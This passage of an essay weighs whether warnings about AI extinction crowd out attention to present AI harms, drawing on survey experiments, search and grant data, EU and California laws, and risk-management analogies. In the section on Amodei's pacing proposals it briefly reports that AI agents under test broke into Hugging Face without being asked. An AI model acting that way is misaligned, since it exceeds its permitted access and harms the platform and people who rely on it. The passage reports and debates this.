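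Their recommendation was milder than *Nature*'s headline. They wanted some research on existential risk to continue and granted that discussion of rogue AI could draw policymakers' attention to safety, but they worried that such an emotive subject might backfire. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch later took a similar position. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) said that the group took long-term risks seriously, but that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence received "outsized attention" while existing models already needed urgent governance. The view that long-term risks get too much attention is much easier to defend than the view that people should stop discussing them, since it requires only that the balance of attention be wrong.

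### A pool that can grow

Richards and colleagues wrote that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention from current AI problems. This doesn't follow just because attention is limited. AI takes up only part of what people think about, so concern about AI as a whole can grow at the expense of sport, celebrities or tax policy.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, set out both possibilities. He is a mathematician who has tried to work in both fields but says his heart is mostly with AI safety. He treated the two as neighbouring parts of a larger field, which covers all systematic thinking about the consequences of AI for society. If that larger field gets a fixed amount of attention, any attention AI safety gains is taken from AI ethics. But attention to AI safety might also make people realise that the whole field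 matters, which would increase the total, and some of the increase would probably go to AI ethics.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI ethics begins with 20 units of attention and AI safety with 5, and that a series of open letters then raises safety to 15. The effect on ethics depends on the new total amount of attention.

| Invented case | Total | Safety | Ethics | Ethics' share of the total |
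|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letters | 25 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| The pool stays fixed | 25 | 15 | 10 | 40% |
| The pool grows slightly | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| The pool grows as much as safety does | 35 | 15 | 20 | 57% |
| The pool grows more than safety does | 40 | 15 | 25 | 62.5% |

Attention to ethics grows only if total attention to ethics and safety grows by more than attention to safety does. If safety gains 10 units while the total grows from 25 to 30, attention is not zero-sum, but attention to ethics still falls by a quarter, from 20 units to 15.

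Ethics' share of the total falls in every case, even when the pool grows to 40 and ethics gets more attention than before. This may explain part of the disagreement. A bias researcher who sees extinction taking up far more of the newspaper coverage than it used to may feel that safety has pushed the field aside, while someone who counts grants, staff or articles about bias might find more of them than ever. Which measure matters depends on the use. Five more units of funding pay for more research whatever the share, but a minister with time for one AI bill this year will choose the issue that ranks first.

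Häggström called the direction of the effect an empirical question and said the evidence so far was inconclusive. The answer may also differ between resources. Time for debate in the United States Congress is close to fixed, so an hour spent on one bill is unavailable for others. Research funding and the number of people who study AI can grow over several years. Concern about extinction could therefore crowd out a bill on automated hiring one spring and lead to more funding for research on the subject three years later.

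### When worries compete

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised a version of the distraction argument before the extinction statement existed. The economist Daron Acemoglu had advised readers of a newspaper article to recognise the harms AI was already causing and to stop worrying about evil superintelligence. Alexander responded with analogies in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He argued that nobody dismisses the risk of famine in 2100 because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, and that a small fall in share prices today is no reason to dismiss warnings of an economic collapse.

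These examples show that it is a mistake to infer from AI's present harms that it will not do worse later. *Nature*'s headline could lead readers to make the same inference, but Richards and colleagues don't rely on it, because they argue separately that extinction is improbable. The climate example differs from AI in that cutting carbon emissions helps with both this decade's fires and the next century's famines, whereas work on AI's present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, as Brauner and Chan acknowledged.

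Alexander then asked when worrying about one thing reduces worry about another. He tried parallel arguments, such as telling people to stop worrying about nuclear war and worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead, or to forget pandemic preparedness because people are dying of pneumonia now. He thought nobody would seriously argue this way. If so, it would be odd that people argue this way about AI.

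His readers disagreed, and some had good counterexamples. One remembered articles from early 2020 that told people to worry about flu instead of a new virus that had infected only a few thousand people. So people do argue this way about other subjects, and the example shows how badly the advice can turn out. Others pointed to donors, who constantly choose between poverty at home and poverty abroad because they have a fixed sum to give. Another reader suggested that a worry crowds out others only when it already takes up a large share of attention. By that standard, Acemoglu's complaint was premature, and *Nature*'s editors had a stronger case because they wrote a month after the extinction statement had made headlines around the world.

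Another suggestion was that the scarce resource is credibility. The public may listen only a few times in a generation to warnings that something from science fiction is a real and urgent danger. If it stops listening, it could also ignore people with more ordinary complaints about AI. Talk of extinction would then harm AI ethics even in a growing pool, but only if the warnings lost the public's trust.

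### Whether the warnings serve the companies

The editors argued that doomsday talk benefits technology firms, but people who became convinced that an industry might kill everyone would have good reason to shut it down. They would surely give up more to prevent extinction than to prevent biased hiring. Companies might still gain if investors heard only that the product was extraordinarily powerful and governments did nothing. But technology firms also have an interest in playing down the risk of extinction. Agüera y Arcas worked for Google, and Nick Clegg, who said that current problems with AI deserved full attention, was Meta's president of global affairs. Affiliation with a company doesn't show which side a person will take, let alone which side is right.

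In 2026 the leaders of AI companies asked for their own industry to slow down, which gave critics a new way to examine the charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). And that July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thought that within six to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

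He wanted a slowdown rather than a halt, and hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for research on making AI systems safe before they reached critical levels of capability. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where necessary. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support.

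The editors had said that doomsday talk weakened the case for regulation, but the heads of the leading companies were now using the danger to argue for restraint. This fits poorly with the editors' account of how the companies benefit. Amodei wanted binding rules as well as voluntary ones, since only binding rules would cover companies that refused to cooperate. President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His answer fits the editors' belief that governments see powerful AI as a prize to compete for, though nothing suggests that Amodei's warning gave him that view. It also shows that executives have limited influence over policy.

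One reason to take Amodei at his word is his consistency. He asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing in 2023, long before Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, he again complained that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI. He also acknowledged in his September essay that such advocacy got Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

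In November Amodei added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. His proposals would have developers assess the risks before training a new frontier model, let the government block training as well as release, and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei opposed broad preemption, which would let federal law override the states' own AI laws. A company hoping to deal with one friendly regulator would normally want preemption, so his opposition counts in his favour.

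Suspicion came from both the political left and right. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption from that law "a ruse". An agreement among the largest companies to slow down would have the form of a cartel whatever its motive, and it would let each company save money on an extremely expensive race without falling behind the others.

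Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list on the stock market. A company that is ahead keeps its lead if it persuades everyone to slow down. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observed that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the listing. He also rejected a comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. This is a sound objection to the voluntary scheme and a reason to prefer the binding law that Amodei also wanted.

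The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would benefit established companies, because they can afford compliance costs that would ruin newcomers. It adds that regulation could protect them from freely available models, perhaps their greatest long-term competition. It also alleges that the likely evaluators have ties to Anthropic. METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, extends the accusation to almost the whole AI safety field. If the ties are a problem, a government could choose and pay the evaluators itself. Amodei's November proposals partly allow this by providing for tests by public agencies.

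The argument about newcomers has some merit. Amodei wanted rules for companies at the frontier, which would exempt a small firm building a modest product. But a firm hoping to overtake Anthropic would have to reach the frontier, and would bear the full burden of the rules just as it became a serious rival. However, slowing the leaders also gives everyone behind them time to catch up.

Most of what Amodei proposed is therefore compatible with either reading, since a sincere person and a would-be monopolist would both want competitors to slow down. The steps Anthropic took alone are more informative, because they set the company back without binding its rivals. But they are fairly small, and the six-week delay is the company's own claim. Mowshowitz, who thinks the industry needs much stricter safety practices, observed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests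 and sometimes doesn't. The motives may be mixed. A Financial Times column, republished in The Irish Times as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, found it natural to suspect a cosy cartel or an attempt to forestall outside regulation, but supported a slowdown anyway. The columnist argued that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power because those industries can do huge damage.

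A warning can also be self-interested without distracting from present harms. If Amodei's proposals created a cartel, competitors and customers would suffer, but a family wrongly accused of fraud by a welfare algorithm would be no worse off unless officials neglected its case to work on his proposals. The editors would have some reason to complain about that, because the government testing he proposed covers biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security, but not bias or surveillance. Yet the Hugging Face attack had already happened when Amodei wrote. The Financial Times columnist remarked that nobody needs to fear extinction to worry about swarms of rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet. Loss of control over AI systems was by then a present harm as well as part of doomsday predictions, so a regulator who investigated the attack would have been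 working on both.

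## Evidence on whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

Researchers can test part of the distraction argument directly by showing extinction warnings to some people but not others, then asking all of them about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They cited *Nature*'s editorial as an example of the view that immediate problems are more urgent than speculative ones. They had no obvious wish to help people who fear extinction, and Hoes called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

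### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introductory text. Other groups read five headlines about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

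In Study 1, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. If they also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines on those ratings.

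| What participants rated about immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

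A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of 69 tests would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the adjusted P values are higher to allow for the number of tests. Most of the estimates in the table are positive, so people who had read about extinction rated immediate risks slightly higher, if anything. Only the rise in Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from chance.

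The exception is some evidence against the claim in the paper's title. In Study 2 the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points, in line with the distraction argument. The adjusted P value only just misses the significance threshold, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result. Study 3 found a small rise instead. Its P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among the people in that study, though a fall of 0.1 remains possible. However, Study 3 included only Americans, while half the participants in Study 2 were British, so Study 3 could not have detected an effect that occurred mainly among the British.

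The impact scale is also the hardest to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as highly as that of immediate risks, although the end of humanity would have a larger impact than biased hiring. Perhaps they were rating how much each outcome mattered to their own lives, or did not take the existential questions literally. Either way, the fall in Study 2 and its absence in Study 3 are both weak evidence. The ratings of capability and likelihood are better evidence, and they don't suggest that the warnings distracted people. Hoes and Gilardi were more cautious in their text than in their title, writing that they found no consistent evidence that the warnings systematically distract people.

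All of this evidence concerns what people think when a survey prompts them. Every participant had to answer questions about immediate risks, so the survey itself drew their attention to the subject. A person can also rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story inside. Legislatures and funders also have to divide limited time and money. The public might hear much less about biased algorithms and still report being just as worried about them in a poll.

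Another difficulty is that the experiments took place about a year after the open letters of 2023, so all the participants, including the control group, had lived through a year of coverage. If that coverage had already lowered people's concern about present harms, five more headlines would probably have made little difference, and Hoes and Gilardi would have missed the effect.

In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This describes the result fairly if "alertness" means the public's alertness, not that of institutions.

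An earlier and much smaller survey had similar results. *Are AI safety and AI ethics memtic rivals* describes the survey, which Friedrich ran as a four-week project for an AI governance course in October 2023. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' copy of the write-up, his respondents were students. He varied the order of his questions so that some respondents thought about AI safety before they answered questions about AI bias, and others did the reverse. In a forum comment, *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, he reported a correlation of 0.28 between concern about the two subjects, so people who worried about one tended to worry somewhat more about the other. Respondents who had considered safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they were more willing to support policies against it.

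A short student project is weak evidence on its own, and the positive correlation may only mean that some people worry about everything. But if each person had a fixed amount of concern about AI, people who worried more about safety should have worried less about bias.

### Which messages move people to act

Concern about a risk does not always lead people to sign a petition or call a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

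Messages about jobs did best overall, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This test compared messages with one another and did not measure whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs, so it could not detect distraction. But it makes distraction of the public less plausible, because a warning that moves people less than any other is unlikely to displace their concern about jobs and children. The exact ranking is less certain, since each theme was represented by only three messages. One oddly worded message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health.

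Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after newspapers covered suicides by people who had confided in chatbots. A present harm therefore drew people's interest to regulation after two years of extinction warnings had not. This counts against the idea that the warnings had left the public unable to care about other harms, but it also suggests that they did little to increase overall attention to AI's risks, as some of their defenders had hoped they would.

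Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they think this will create public demand for measures against AI risks in general. If others who fear extinction follow this advice, their fear will lead them to publicise present harms.

### Policy, searches and grants in 2023

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a critique of exaggerated claims about AI, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He separated the claim about individual opinions, which the experiments address, from a claim about the coalitions that influence public policy, and thought events had not supported the second claim either. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's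 work since 2023, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

The evidence for this second judgement is much less clear. In late 2023, a researcher in AI governance made the most systematic attempt to collect it, complaining that people were asserting or denying the distraction claim without looking at any data. He acknowledged that he worked closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp. He considered government policy, online searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism, and thought none of the five was conclusive by itself.

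His main evidence on policy was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. If the extinction warnings had distracted the White House, the order might have covered little besides rogue AI. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it quite comprehensive. The researcher had seen critics object that the order would be hard to enforce, but not that it neglected present harms. He also listed seven bipartisan bills that members of Congress had introduced between June and November, on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The bills are weaker evidence than the order, because members can introduce as many as they like.

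The search data are harder to interpret. Interest in AI as a whole rose sharply in 2023, so searches for extinction and for algorithmic bias could both have risen even if interest in one was reducing interest in the other. The researcher corrected for general interest in AI, then assumed that the remaining causes of searches about extinction were unrelated to the remaining causes of searches about present harms. A Senate hearing that covered both extinction and copyright would break this assumption, because it would raise searches for both.

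Under these assumptions, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction (a typical swing in that series) lowered searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. He called effects of this size relatively weak. For ten of the 14 topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He admitted that the model was certainly inaccurate, since it left out other likely causes, and that copyright was a poor measure because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

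He did not discuss a pattern in the four clear effects. Searches fell for two subjects, copyright and, very slightly, "AI ethics", but rose for an organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, and a person, the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of talk about AI extinction. Four results out of 14 are too few to establish anything. But journalists who write about extinction often look for someone who disagrees, which could make the critics famous while drawing readers away from the problems the critics wanted to discuss. The researcher also found that Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps around or soon after the extinction warnings, but that too may only reflect their part in a well-publicised argument.

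Grants are a better measure because they pay for work. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. It also increased its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable. The researcher warned that foundations take months to decide on grants, and that his figures could rule out only the worst and most immediate effects.

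The figures also come mainly from two foundations that already supported AI ethics. Displacement would be easier to find among donors who were still deciding in 2023 which kind of AI work to support. The total would also have to include later years, because a donor who became worried about extinction that spring might not have moved any money until 2024 or 2025.

His comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Defenders of extinction warnings sometimes point out that hardly anyone accuses climate campaigners of distracting the public from overfishing or habitat loss. He suspected that this was because few environmentalists care only about present damage, and thought the accusation might even have some basis. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets far more attention. The share of deaths linked to air pollution has fallen over three decades,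 but it might have fallen faster if nobody had worried about the climate.

He concluded that the data gave some reason to think the warnings had not so far reduced the attention or resources given to present harms. He also came to think the question was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about.

### The British summit and the visibility gap

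The British summit of November 2023 gave critics their best evidence of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The governance researcher accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but considered the executive order stronger evidence against it. The organisers had said in advance that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and automation.

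That explanation is reasonable only if those other processes had enough political support. A meeting of heads of government can make a problem more prominent than a technical committee can. If ministers treated the summit as the place where serious AI policy happened, the division of labour would have set back work on present harms.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argued that a "visibility gap" had opened between real consequences and speculative risks, because the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI had given priority to catastrophic and existential risks. The researchers, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, also objected that technical specialists with a narrow idea of safety had dominated both the summit and the G7 process. Engineers might, for example,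 define safety as a model's resistance to misuse and never discuss the workers who label its training data.

To fill the gap, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, covering individuals, society and the biosphere. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. The review shows that researchers had documented a wide range of harms, so a government that ignored them could not claim they were unknown. It does not measure how much attention governments gave those harms, which would have required examining the agendas, communiqués and budgets of the summit and the G7 process as carefully as the research.

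The later summits offer a rough check on the claim. If attention to extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention when governments lost interest in extinction. Policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025, but JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in his speech there that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, promoted €109 billion of planned investment. So at least some of the attention that had gone to extinction moved to economic growth. People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms may have been competing for attention with investment more than with each other.

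Some safety advocates think that attention to present harms crowds out concern about extinction instead. One newsletter writer argued that the ethics camp's causes had made "safety" a toxic word for the Trump administration and many members of Congress, who were willing to listen to arguments about extinction once someone could explain them. This claim is no better tested than the original one, but each camp can blame the other when governments lose interest in AI's risks altogether. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, he ended its provisions on both bias and extreme risks.

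### Laws since 2023

On legislation, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that AI companies had reversed the tobacco industry's method. Tobacco executives asked for more research into the harm their products were doing. In his account, AI executives shift attention to harm their products might do one day, which makes current problems look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built.

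His main example was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. He wrote that Commission documents from 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In a September 2023 speech, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

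He describes a sequence of events but offers no direct evidence that the first caused the last. He concedes that the executives probably did not plan the strategy together, and that politicians and journalists may simply have found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. The law also doesn't fit his account well. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank hostile to extinction talk, noted with relief that von der Leyen's extinction language did not appear in the AI Act.

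The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on it on 8 December 2023, less than three months after her speech. It bans some practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and places duties on organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes, including hiring, education, credit and policing. These provisions all concern present harms, and legislators kept them through the year of the extinction warnings. During the negotiations, legislators also added rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and the makers of the most powerful models must now assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice for those companies, published in 2025, lists loss of control as one such risk.

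Later events give the critics more support. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties are meant to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs, schooling and credit. But companies already have to assess the risk of losing control of their models under the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

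But the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech and well after governments had begun to lose interest in extinction. It said the delay would reduce burdens on business and allow time for missing technical standards. The omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which are both present harms. The desire to help European companies compete explains the delay better than fear of extinction does.

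Extreme risks and present harms are most likely to compete during enforcement, because a regulator has a fixed number of staff even when a law covers both. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* reported a contest over which risks European enforcement should put first. One side was effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. If officials trained in that tradition assigned most of the staff to catastrophic risks, the EU AI Act's protections against present harms could weaken without any change to its text.

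California has legislated on both catastrophic risk and present harms. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk the year before, signed a milder one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. Two weeks later he signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who talk about suicide. He also vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers, saying its restrictions were too broad.

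The legislature passed all three bills, so the earlier attention to catastrophe had not stopped it from dealing with work or children. A critic could still point out that the employment bill, which addressed a present harm, failed while the bill on extreme risk became law. But Newsom objected to the employment bill because of its effect on businesses, and he might have raised that objection in any year.

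### Displacement inside institutions

The evidence has most weakened the claim that extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no reliable sign that the warnings make people less worried about those harms, and people seem less gripped by the warnings than by stories about jobs and children. The evidence also weakens the simple form of the claim that the warnings would drive present harms out of legislation, since lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento wrote rules for both kinds of risk after 2023.

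The editors' complaint could still be true in a weaker form, if institutions act on present harms but do less than they would have without the warnings. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, and lists of laws can't settle it because they omit bills that a busy committee never reached. A better test would compare similar institutions exposed to different amounts of extinction talk. Researchers could count the hours that state legislative committees spent on automated hiring or facial recognition, then compare states where members took up a bill on catastrophic risk with states where nobody did. They would have to account for states with many technology companies, which tend to hold more hearings on all AI issues.

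They could also check whether newspaper editors who ran a story about extinction published fewer stories about bias in the following weeks. A similar check could cover foundations that began to fund AI work after 2023. If ethics lost hours, articles or grants wherever extinction gained them, that would support *Nature*'s editorial with a comparison that the quoted parts lack.

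## The objection from the cost of being wrong

Even if warnings about extinction take some attention away from present harms, accepting that loss might be better than overlooking a real danger. Price and Connelly based their July 2023 rebuttal on this argument. Price developed it alone in "Big bang, low bar", which *Royal Society Open Science* published in May 2024.

Both men had a professional stake in the subject through their present and past posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Until 2021 Price was also academic director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which tries to cover both immediate and long-term risks. A centre that studies extinction could suffer if people stopped talking about it, as the editorial urged. But both men disclosed these posts in a footnote, and readers can check their argument without trusting them.

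The objection begins with a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The next question is who must follow this rule. The philosopher Heather Douglas holds people responsible for considering what would happen if they were wrong. Emergency rooms test many people with chest pain who aren't having a heart attack, because sending home one who is (a false negative) is far worse than an unnecessary test (a false positive). Criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Douglas considered exempting scientists from this duty and decided they should meet the same standard as everyone else.

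Price and Connelly argue that the duty also applied to *Nature*. No institution yet had the job of judging warnings about AI, so the responsibility fell on any that could influence the discussion. Leading AI researchers had warned of the danger, and the editors dismissed it without assembling comparable expertise on the other side, let alone enough to justify near-certainty.

This argument does not require extinction to be likely, and Price and Connelly say they are not taking sides on whether it is. Someone who put the chance at one in 1,000 could accept every step.

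The step about expertise is the easiest to dispute. The editors had spoken to researchers who shared their view, and Price acknowledges major figures on both sides. Richards and colleagues, who work on AI themselves, consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. Price replies that experts who want to dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than experts who want to keep it under consideration, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm.

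The emergency room is a good example of this rule and its limit. Doctors accept many false alarms because each one leads only to a blood test or a heart tracing. They would accept far fewer if each one led to surgery. Research into extinction risk is like the blood test, while the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wanted is more like surgery, so the rule supports research much more readily than a halt.

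### The Challenger comparison

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, elastic seals in its booster rockets, had failed because of cold weather. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied them, had warned his managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for a delay, and the managers at first agreed. NASA officials objected on a conference call, and one asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

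Price concludes from this that safety experts often say things nobody wants to hear, and that people whose plans would suffer have a reason to attack the experts' motives. He argues that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the experts' credibility. He thinks the editors broke this rule when they compared concern about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand.

He also concedes that the cases differ. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody had yet built the kind of AI that people feared. NASA had committees with the authority to assess a warning. The difference that matters most to Price is the number of lives at stake, which was seven on Challenger and could be eight billion with AI.

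Price reports that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. The figures come from *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report on the disaster. Feynman treats the managers' figure as their estimate of the risk rather than a target, and points out that a shuttle that safe could fly every day for 300 years with an expected loss of only one. His reading makes the comparison more useful to Price, because managers who miss a target may know it, while NASA's managers apparently believed that the shuttle was already a thousand times safer than their engineers did.

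Experts who warn of a danger can still underestimate it, as the engineers probably did. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the danger and found that it had not fallen appreciably over the first 25 flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper report that NASA put the chance of disaster at one in nine on each of the first nine missions and one in ten on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. On those figures, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 earlier flights safely, so either it was very lucky or the new estimates are somewhat high.

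However, the people who warned about Challenger were right, and one such case cannot show how often warnings are right. NASA had also received an estimate that proved far too gloomy. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, General Electric calculated during the Apollo programme that NASA had less than a 5 per cent chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home. This experience strengthened NASA's preference for good design over calculating risks. The estimate may therefore have helped to discredit the methods that could have exposed the shuttle's dangers. *Nature*'s editors might have cited this as an example of the harm a false alarm can do.

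### The aviation benchmark

Price thinks AI should be much safer than the shuttle, and suggests commercial aviation as a standard. He assumes 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. That makes 36.5 million flights a year, or one serious accident in about 12 million, which he rounds to one in 10 million. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

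Price is about right on the number of flights but underestimates the number of fatal accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights and eight fatal accidents in 2025. Between 2021 and 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights. That makes fatal accidents roughly twice as common as Price assumed, though the difference hardly matters for such a rough benchmark.

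A bigger problem is that the airline figure is a risk per flight, and Price does not say what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. It might be a new model, a year, or the whole future of the technology. If developers released 100 powerful models a year and each had a one in 10 million chance of ending humanity, the risk would be one in 100,000 a year. Price also moves from the risk people should accept to the risk they should take seriously, but these can differ because people often investigate a danger and then decide to live with it.

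### How low the bar goes

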